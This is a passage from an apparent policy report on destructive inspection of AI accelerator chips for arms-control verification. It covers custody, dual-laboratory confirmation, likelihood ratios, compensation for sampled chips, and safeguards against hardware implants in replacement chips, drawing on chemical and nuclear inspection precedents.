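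The control had worked as intended, but its result caused trouble when it became public without its label. Planted changes in a chip's reference layout carry the same risk. If someone leaked a laboratory's raw list of mismatches, newspapers could report 40 alterations in a chip that had none. To guard against this, the inspectorate could give a hash of its list of planted changes to both sides and several uninvolved states. After a leak, it could reveal that list, and those states could confirm that the inspectorate had not made up the explanation afterwards. The list should include a long random number so that nobody can work out the planted changes by testing guesses against the hash.

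The OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full reports, because they could reveal which laboratories took part, so outsiders had to trust its account of the 3Q. Shulgin (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, objected on Russia's behalf that the OPCW had passed the chemical and spectral data only to London. He said Russia would accept no conclusion until its experts had seen those data and had access to the victims. The secrecy protected the laboratories from pressure, but it also gave Russia a reason to reject their work.

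Russia raised another objection that no custody record could have answered. In *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative*, Nebenzia (2018) pointed out that one victim's blood still contained intact nerve agent 18 days after her exposure. He suggested that somebody had injected it shortly before the sampling. The OPCW's chain of custody began when its team drew the blood, so it could not rule out earlier tampering in the hospital. An operator could similarly claim that the verifier's spies had altered a chip in its rack a year before the inspection.

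The custody rules settled which chemical was in the samples and whom it had poisoned for states that trusted the OPCW, but they did not persuade Russia or establish who had made the chemical. That summer, two people fell ill in Amesbury, near Salisbury. OPCW (2018) reports that its laboratories found the same chemical in samples from that incident, one of them at a concentration of 97 to 98%. The match supported the earlier finding because mishandling of the Salisbury samples could not explain it, although anyone who believed that Britain had staged both poisonings would not be persuaded.

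Russia received no portions of the samples because it was the accused state, not the inspected one. Russia, Iran and China had proposed a joint investigation, which the OPCW's Executive Council rejected by 15 votes to six, with 17 abstentions. A chip dispute could leave another state in the same position. If the laboratory finds a change that someone made at the factory, suspicion shifts from the operator to the manufacturer, whose government may have had nobody present at the examination. An agreement could let that government send an observer as soon as a finding points to the factory, while part of the die is left.

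### The Flashbots notes

Some blockchain developers have considered the same problem from a buyer's point of view. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain, concerns chips that promise to keep programs secret even from the machine's owner. The participants wanted buyers to be able to trust such a chip without trusting its manufacturer. They thought it was not enough for a buyer to take a few spare chips apart in private, because the manufacturer and the operator might collude, and the operator has to convince many parties at once. They did not arrive at a finished protocol, but they sketched how one might begin:

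1. The manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite.
2. Optionally, it registers some deliberately altered chips among them and commits to a secret list of which ones they are.
3. A public source of random numbers selects the chips for destruction. Whistleblowers can nominate others by putting down a deposit, which would presumably discourage frivolous claims.
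4. The verifiers publish their results, and then the manufacturer reveals its list.
5. The random source assigns the remaining chips to the buyers, so the manufacturer cannot steer an altered chip to a chosen victim.

The planted chips are meant to expose lazy verifiers, but the participants could not say what should happen if a verifier receives a chip from the list and does not flag it. The verifier may have missed the change, or the manufacturer may have lied about making one. They were equally unsure what to do when a verifier flags a chip that is not on the list. The verifier may have found a real trojan, made an honest mistake or invented the finding, and once the chip is destroyed, the ledger contains only the conflicting claims.

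Planting the changes in the reference layout would settle the case of the missed alteration, because anyone could later compare the doctored file with the original. It would not help with a finding that nobody planted, which is the kind an operator and a laboratory would dispute.

For that case, the participants suggested holding the examination in public, as some vote recounts are. But a fully public examination of an accelerator would expose its vendor's design. A compromise might be to admit engineers from a few uninvolved states and publish only the images of the disputed spot.

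The participants also asked whether a verifier could stop halfway and use the rest of the chip as evidence. They worried that a chip that has stopped working can no longer be used to prove its own identity. They mentioned a hardware watermark as a possible solution but did not develop it. For an accelerator, the photographs that link the server slot to the edge of the die could identify the chip without any change to it.

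### Stopping while something is left

A procedure for accelerators could combine these ideas with dual custody. Nobody appears to have published one, so the following sequence is an inference:

1. Before the laboratory opens the package, both sides give several uninvolved states hashes of the reference layout, the maker's revision history and any planted changes.
2. The laboratory pauses before each important step that it cannot undo, such as thinning the back of the die. Either side can ask for more images within 24 hours. After that, the work continues even if one side has not replied.
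3. Both sides watch the imaging and receive a hash of each file as the microscope records it.
4. If the analysts find a mismatch they cannot explain, the laboratory stops. Both sides sign a description of the spot, and the die goes under both locks.
5. The operator states in writing which explanation it favours.
6. A second laboratory images the same spot with its own microscope while both sides watch.
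7. The two sides jointly draw more chips from the same lot, and a laboratory goes straight to the disputed spot in each.

The operator has to commit to an explanation before the later steps. Otherwise, it could change its explanation after every result and never have to concede. If an undocumented revision explains the finding, other chips from that revision should have the same circuit, but they should not if the cause was damage during preparation. Examining more chips therefore tests the operator's claim, although finding none with the circuit still cannot show that the first chip was sound.

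Those chips take much less time to examine than the first because the laboratory can skip nearly all the imaging. A square 0.1 millimetres on a side covers one part in 80,000 of an 800 square millimetre die. The laboratory still has to remove the layers above the spot, which destroys each chip.

The hashes can only expose edits made after hashing. If a laboratory fakes an image before anyone computes its hash, the hash will still match, so the second laboratory has to examine the die itself.

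However, a suspicious wire may run down into layers that are still covered, and if the analysts stop there, they can't tell whether it disables the security module or leads nowhere. Following it usually destroys the spot where they found it, so it would make sense to wait until the second laboratory has confirmed the wire, and then have both laboratories image each new layer around it. If a synchrotron is available, its X-rays might trace the wire without any further stripping. An operator that refuses to allow the second set of images should lose the right to call the first set fake.

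### How much one report should count

Forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true. For a disputed chip, the useful comparison is between a chip that was already altered when the inspectors removed it and one that was sound at that moment:

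LR = P(report of an alteration, given an altered chip) / P(report of an alteration, given a sound chip)

To update a belief, one multiplies the odds before the report by this ratio.

Suppose that 1% of the chips in a random draw are altered, so the odds that any one of them is altered are 1 to 99. The laboratory reports 90% of altered chips and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. An altered chip is therefore 90 times as likely to be reported as a sound one (0.9 / 0.01), and a report raises the odds to 90 to 99, a probability of 48%. On these figures, even when a fairly good laboratory reports an alteration, the chip is slightly more likely to have been sound.

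The second laboratory then images the same spot. Suppose it confirms 95% of real alterations but also 5% of mistaken ones, since both laboratories can mistake the same scratch for an alteration. A confirmation therefore has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. This brings the combined ratio to 90 × 19 = 1,710 and raises the probability to about 95%.

So far the calculation allows only for honest mistakes. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that somebody plants an alteration in a sound chip or swaps the chip for an altered one, and that both laboratories then report what they see. The probability of two positive reports on a sound chip becomes 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.0055, and the ratio falls to (0.9 × 0.95) / 0.0055, or about 155. If better custody cuts the chance of planting or swapping to 0.02%, the ratio rises to about 1,221.

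| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the chip was altered |
|---|---|---|
| One report, honest mistakes only | 90 | 48% |
| A second laboratory confirms the spot | 1,710 | 95% |
| The same, with a 0.5% chance of planting or swapping | 155 | 61% |
| The same, with a 0.02% chance of planting or swapping | 1,221 | 93% |

The last two rows differ only in custody. With the weaker custody, the probability would stay below 70% even if the microscopes were perfect, because most of the remaining doubt is about what people might have done to the chip.

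All these inputs are invented, and the chance of planting would be the hardest to measure. A hostile operator will put it at 20% and the verifier at zero. The two sides will also start from different odds. If inspectors took the chip because it had behaved oddly, a neutral observer might start at 20% instead of 1%, and the first report alone would raise that to 96%. The laboratory should therefore report how often it makes each kind of error and leave the starting odds to the governments, which may still disagree but can then see which number they disagree about.

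### Who altered it, and why

A high probability that a chip was altered does not show who altered it. If a factory added a circuit, the images look the same whether the operator ordered it or knew nothing about it. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1, so the images are not evidence for one over the other.

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iran. In 2003, the IAEA's swipes from the enrichment plant at Natanz revealed particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said it had never produced. Inspectors found more at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had renovated after at first refusing to allow swipes there. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts bought abroad through intermediaries. More swipes in Iran could not settle this, because inspectors would expect to find such particles whether Iran had enriched the uranium itself or imported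 it on the parts. The IAEA needed evidence from the supplier's side, and in 2005 Pakistan sent it centrifuge parts for comparison. That September, the IAEA's Director General reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium had come from.

The analysis of the particles had been right from the beginning, but later evidence mostly did not support the conclusion that they showed secret enrichment. Iran's conduct at the workshop had made it look guilty, and it did have other nuclear activities to hide. For an altered chip, the evidence comparable to the Pakistani parts would be chips from the same lot that never reached the operator, and the purchase records of everyone who had owned the suspect chip.

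Chemical weapons investigators are trying to learn more about a sample's origin from the sample itself. OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers, explains that impurities and other traces can help reveal how someone made a substance and whether two samples are related. The advisers describe this analysis as only one part of a wider investigation and note that incidents are rare and reference data limited. Chip investigators would have even less reference data, since there is no public collection of trojans from real accelerators to compare a new one with.

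What the circuit does may be the best clue to its origin. A circuit that forges certificates of compliance benefits the operator, while one that leaks the operator's keys makes the operator look more like a victim than a cheat. A wire that leads nowhere may be left over from an earlier design. Even a useful backdoor might be a test feature that an engineer forgot to remove, and only documents or witnesses could distinguish that from sabotage.

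Cankaya raises the same difficulty for monitoring computing work, where a failed check could result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. States that can always blame a malfunction have less reason to fear being caught, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya proposes that the two sides test the system to learn its typical false alarms, then agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. Cankaya leaves the design of those steps open and asks what experience with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons could contribute.

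The Iranian case suggests that such a procedure can be slow to reach a finding. Tracing most of the particles took more than two years, and some questions remained open even then. An agreement on chips would need a rule for the meantime. Under one possible rule, the verifier would stop accepting certificates from any chip in the affected lot as soon as a second laboratory confirmed an alteration, but any penalty would wait until investigators knew who was responsible. The verifier would then no longer depend on suspect hardware, and an operator that had bought the chips in good faith would not have to admit to something it did not do.

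## Replacement chips and the fear of implants

An operator who did nothing wrong still loses a chip, and its server has an empty slot while the two sides argue over the finding. Somebody has to replace the chip or pay the operator for the loss. The operator may also fear that a replacement that has been in a rival state's hands contains an implant, which is a component or modification added to finished hardware to spy on its user or sabotage their work. The proposals for inspecting AI chips don't cover replacement, so any rule for it is an inference from other fields.

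### What could come back

A full examination leaves a stripped die, pieces of the lid and perhaps some memory stacks. Nobody would install these, so they can't bring an implant into a server. They are also the only physical evidence in a dispute, and an operator who got them back could destroy or alter them. They should stay under both sides' locks until the dispute period ends, and then both sides should watch the laboratory destroy them.

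The accelerator's circuit board travels with it, and inspectors might also want the tray that holds several boards or the metal plate that cools them. These parts may still work afterwards, so an operator short of spares would be tempted to reuse them. A plain cooling plate has no electronics and is fairly easy to check. A board has power regulators and small controllers, and a tray may have a management processor that can control the whole server. An implant there could do serious harm without touching the accelerator. It is safest to leave the tray and the plate in the data centre unless somebody suspects them.

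A replacement chip is the operator's biggest worry because it starts processing customers' data and model weights as soon as it is installed. The verifier worries too, because an operator who wanted more altered chips in its data centre could try to bring them in as replacements for the ones inspectors had taken.

### Who owes the operator a chip

The cost rules for nuclear inspections are a useful start, although inspectors take only a few grams of uranium at a time, so the value of their samples hardly matters. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for its agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires each side to pay its own expenses if the state is a member of the agency. The IAEA pays for any additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request. It also repays "extraordinary expenses" caused by a specific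 request, including those of companies in the state, but only if it agreed to beforehand. Claims for other damage fall under international law, which in practice means one government pursuing the agency on a company's behalf.

On a generous reading, this would make the verifier pay for a chip it chose to destroy. But the text does not settle whether the cost of sampling includes the value of the sample, so an operator would be unwise to rely on that reading. An agreement on chips should list the chip, the technician's time and the lost computing work as expenses that the verifier has agreed to repay. The dispute procedure in the IAEA's template could also work for compensation. Each side names an arbitrator, those two choose a chairman, and the decisions of the three bind both sides.

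Under product-safety law, by contrast, the inspected party has put something on the market. Regulation 2019/1020 (European Union, 2024) requires member states to let their authorities acquire product samples, even under a false identity, and reverse-engineer them. If a product breaks the rules, a state may let its authority reclaim all its costs, including testing and storage, from the company responsible. Before most decisions, the company has at least ten working days to respond. The articles on powers and costs do not require anyone to replace a sample.

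This is one of the clearest legal powers to take a product apart on suspicion, and it will soon apply to more electronics. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of part of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, gives 11 December 2027 as the date from which the regulation will cover "products with digital elements", which probably include accelerators. But the regulation covers products for sale and their suppliers, so it would not obviously let an authority remove a working chip from a customer's server.

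The two systems suggest four possible payers for a chip:

- **The verifier** could pay for every chip it takes. This discourages frivolous inspections, but a verifier with little money would take samples too small to find much.
- **A common fund** could pay, with contributions from all the operators or states in the agreement. The cost would then not affect how many chips the inspectors take.
- **The maker** could pay if the alteration happened at the factory. It may not be a party to the agreement, though, and its bill would not stop at the sample, since the operator would want every chip in the affected lot replaced.
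- **The operator** could bear the loss if it was responsible for a violation, as under the European rule.

Making the verifier pay for the replacement chip unless it finds a violation would be a mistake, because the verifier would then have a financial reason to find one. The sum is small next to the political stakes, but an operator would certainly point out the conflict of interest. A fund avoids the conflict if it pays on the day the chip leaves the building and, as with any penalty, recovers the money from the responsible party only once investigators know who that is.

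### The price of a sample

A 90% chance of catching an alteration present in 1% of chips requires a sample of 230, which would cost $6.9 million at $30,000 per H100. Newer chips cost more, but public prices are hard to find. DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that a Chinese company bought 28 servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for nearly $15 million, or about $536,000 per server.

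The article doesn't give the number of chips in each server, but eight is a reasonable guess. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), a security firm found 374 Blackwell processors through monitoring software that their owners had left open to the internet, and about 86% of them were in groups of eight. At eight per server, each chip would cost about $67,000, and 230 would cost $15.4 million.

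This estimate is probably too high for most operators. American law banned the export of those chips to China, so the price may include a premium for the risk. It also covers the rest of the server. An agreement should not pay such a premium in any case, because a fund that repaid black-market prices would be insuring smugglers. Still, $15.4 million is manageable if many share it. Spread over a stock of 100,000 chips, it comes to $154 per chip for each inspection.

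The lost computing time could cost much more than operators expect. A random draw of 230 from 100,000 chips would take almost every chip from a different server. If the other seven chips in each server sit idle until a replacement arrives, about 1,840 chip slots stop earning money instead of 230. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the loss is roughly $130,000 a day, or $4 million a month. An operator with a spare on the shelf could have the server running again the same day, so the cheapest way to compensate operators for idle servers is to make sure they keep spares.

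Money alone may not replace an older chip. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip it describes as five years old, have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000. An operator refunded only its purchase price could buy about a third of a server. Compensation should therefore match the lawful market price on the day of removal, not the purchase price less wear.

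The replacement also has to match the other accelerators in its server. They often work on a job in step, so a slower chip holds up the others, and one with a different board revision or firmware version may not work with them at all. But the closest match might come from the same production lot as the suspect chip. If the laboratory later finds a change that affects the whole lot, the verifier would stop accepting certificates from the replacement as well. The operator needs the replacement months before the result, so it can't know whether this will happen. It would make sense for the fund to promise a further replacement if the first one is affected.

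Warranties are a smaller problem but could cause a lot of paperwork. The New York Times identified the servers by matching serial numbers in Chinese filings with manufacturers' records, and the records of the server maker Gigabyte included warranty start dates. A maker with such records might refuse a later repair because a chip's serial number had changed or strangers had opened the server. The parties should ask each maker beforehand to accept inspections as authorised work, and the new chip should come with at least as much warranty as the old one had left. The inspectors also need to add the new serial number to their list, or the next inspection will find a chip that isn't on it.

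### How strong the evidence for implants is

Operators have some grounds for fearing that a foreign state might tamper with their hardware, though the strength of the evidence varies a lot from case to case. The strongest evidence concerns the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010 that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. It described how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to surveillance targets, put implants in it and sent it on. Photographs showed people opening a box from Cisco, an American maker of such equipment. Cisco's chief executive wrote to President Obama to complain. Nobody has seriously challenged the newsletter's authenticity.

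The newsletter is strong evidence because it came from inside the agency and described the practice as a success. It was about routers and servers, not accelerators, and it is now 16 years old. But it shows that a capable state once routinely did this to sealed commercial goods in transit, apparently without the customer noticing. A replacement chip for a named operator would travel the same way.

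Bloomberg Businessweek's story of October 2018 is much weaker. Citing 17 unnamed sources, it claimed that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired tested samples of its boards and found nothing. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer story in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced a board with the implant.

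A physical implant should be easier to prove than most espionage, because anyone who has one can put it under a microscope. No specimen has appeared in eight years, so it is reasonable to give the story little weight. People still repeat it, and *Security throughout the semiconductor lifecycle*, a Siemens white paper that promotes tracing chips through the supply chain, presents the discovery at Amazon as fact. Such retellings add no evidence, but they help explain why an operator might insist on protection against implants that nobody has shown to exist.

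In the 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20, suspicion fell on the maker rather than the courier. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice, which gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

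The part about lawmakers was true. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a Senate bill of May 2025 that would have required location verification on advanced chips within 180 days. But a bill about future exports is not evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and the regulator cited no examination of a chip. China has laboratories that could look for a backdoor, so the lack of a published finding is some evidence against one, although a laboratory might miss a backdoor or keep quiet about it.

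In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia flatly denied that its chips contained any of the three and argued that a secret control would be a gift to hackers. The denial carries some weight because Nvidia would lose a great deal of business if it were proven to have lied, but the company offered no independent test that a Chinese operator could check. Both sides also had other motives. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), and CSIS argues that Beijing uses such disputes to promote Chinese chips.

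There is better evidence that American authorities have put tracking devices in shipments of AI servers. The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carries a Reuters report that relies on two people with direct knowledge and five others in the server trade. They said the devices were only in selected shipments under investigation, usually in the packaging. Two of them said some of the devices in one 2024 shipment were inside the servers. Another source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers. Dell said it knew of no such government programme, Nvidia said it does not install secret trackers, and Super Micro would not comment on the authorities' actions.

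Several anonymous sources agree on the main points. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: 'We don't install secret tracking devices in our products'* adds that, according to court documents, a smuggling suspect told accomplices to check a shipment for a tracker. This shows that smugglers expected trackers, but not that the shipment contained one. A tracker in a box also does not interfere with the chip or read its data. An operator has more reason to worry that someone apparently opened servers in transit to install the devices, because the same access would allow something worse.

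Some chip tracking is now quite open. In late 2026, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps confirm where chips are, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese article based on a report in The Register. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that the customer installs the software and that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from everyone who uses it. Software that the customer knows about is not an implant, but a replacement chip could still come with monitoring conditions that the old one did not have. The operator should be able to refuse them.

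### Rules that keep implants out

Inspectors usually can't tell whether an operator's fear of implants is sincere, exaggerated or a pretext, and an agreement doesn't have to settle how well founded it is. It is easier to design the replacement process so that the verifier never has a chance to touch the new chip. The same rules must then also guard against an operator who wants to bring in altered chips of its own.

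| Rule | Protection for the operator | Protection for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that leaves ever returns | Complete for returned parts, none for new chips | None |
| A random draw from the operator's own sealed spares | Strong, because the verifier never has a spare to itself | Weak, unless the laboratory also tests some of the spares |
| Purchase from ordinary supply after the draw | Fair, but someone could intercept the delivery | Good if both sides receive the chip together, poor if the operator receives it alone |
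| Joint quarantine and inspection on arrival | Good against trackers and crude additions, poor against changes inside a die | Good against a swap on arrival, poor against changes inside a die |

The ban on returns is the simplest rule and needs no laboratory to enforce it. It should cover every part that has left the building, including boards, trays and chips that the laboratory never opened. Suppose inspectors take a chip, and a week of X-rays and electrical tests at the laboratory resolves their suspicion. The chip still works and is worth perhaps $67,000, so both sides may want to send it back. But the operator would then need proof that nobody had altered it during that week, which is the original custody problem with the roles reversed. The inspectors would do better to keep it as a used control chip.

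The operator does lose some good parts under the ban, and the fund would have to pay for them too. The ban also does nothing about new chips.

Keeping spares at the data centre better addresses the operator's fear of implants in replacement chips. The operator buys the spares through its normal suppliers, long before anyone knows which chips the inspectors will take. Both sides photograph the spares and seal them in a storeroom at the data centre. Whenever a chip leaves, they jointly draw a spare to replace it. The operator no longer has to fear the verifier's handling of the replacement, because the verifier has seen it only in the operator's presence.

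If replacements come from the operator's storeroom, the operator could stock it with altered chips. Suppose that 1% of the installed chips are altered but 10% of the spares are. Replacing 230 installed chips with spares would remove an average of 2.3 altered chips and add 23, leaving the data centre with more altered chips than before the inspection. Choosing the spares at random can't prevent this, because it only makes the replacements typical of the storeroom's stock.

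The inspectors can close the gap by including the spares in their sample. If a tenth of the stock had been altered, sending 22 spares to the laboratory would give a 90% chance of catching an altered chip, provided the laboratory can recognise the alteration. This would cost about $1.5 million. The inspectors should also check the storeroom's seals and the photographs at every visit, although seals are weak protection inside the operator's own building.

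Buying the replacement after the draw leaves less time to tamper with it, since neither side has had the chip in storage for months. If the buyer doesn't reveal where the chip is going, the delivery is also hard to target. European product inspectors buy samples under a false identity for a similar reason, to stop manufacturers from preparing special ones. But chips under American export control are difficult to buy anonymously, because a licence application has to name the customer.

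Even in ordinary supply, chips bound for a Chinese operator may stop at an American laboratory. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), required independent testing in the United States in the same rule that opened case-by-case review for chips like the H200. The rule's summary gives the purpose as verifying performance specifications, while a BIS press release mentions "performance and security". According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the recipient, and every shipment must go through this review.

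There is no evidence that these laboratories alter chips, and they have no reason to open one when testing its performance. But the operator would receive a chip that a company in a rival state had held, which is what dual custody is meant to prevent. The two governments could agree to let a Chinese observer watch the testing of replacement chips. If they can't agree, a Chinese operator may prefer to take the money or use older spares that it imported before the rule took effect.

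Someone could also escort the shipment. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies once had employees watch a production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate. The article calls this expensive and prone to abuse, and it would be unworkable for millions of chips. But a batch of 230 is small enough to escort, and an escort from each side would make it harder for one dishonest employee to cheat.

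Buying a few extra chips for the laboratory is a much weaker safeguard for the operator than preventing access to the batch. If the fund buys 240 chips and a joint draw sends ten to be taken apart, the laboratory would probably find implants if most of the batch had them. If only one chip has an implant, there is a 96% chance that it ends up in a server, and an attacker who wants to steal a model may need only that one.

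Joint quarantine is useful whichever source the parties choose. A new chip would go to a room outside the server hall, where both sides open and discard the packaging, photograph the board and compare it with others of the same revision. This should find most trackers, since the reported ones were mainly in packaging, and it might find an extra component on a board. An infrared camera like Huang's could check the larger features of a die, but few operators would let anyone take the lid off a chip they intended to use. Huang complains in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* that vendors of security chips do nothing to help users inspect them, so a user can't tell a real chip from a fake. Passing the arrival check therefore gives only modest assurance about the silicon inside.

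Both the operator and the verifier need to be present during the quarantine. An operator alone with the new chip can swap it for an altered one before the inspectors record the serial number, and the operator would again fear implants if the verifier ran the quarantine alone. For the same reason, the operator's technician should install the chip while an inspector watches, as with the removal of the old one.

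Replacement chips help a cheating operator only if they are easier to bring in than other new chips. Data centres buy hardware all the time, and an operator who can bring in a thousand altered accelerators through an ordinary purchase doesn't need to wait for an inspection. An agreement that already controls new arrivals should put replacements through the same checks, at the same entrance, and allow one chip in for each chip out. If the agreement doesn't control new arrivals, strict rules for 230 replacements would achieve very little.

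For most operators, the best arrangement would combine spares with money. On the day of the inspection, the operator installs a spare from the sealed storeroom and the fund pays the current lawful price. The operator uses the money to buy a new spare from its usual suppliers, which goes through the joint quarantine before entering the storeroom. Because the operator could always take the money and leave the slot empty, it would never have to accept a chip it distrusts, and the verifier would not have to judge whether the distrust was reasonable.
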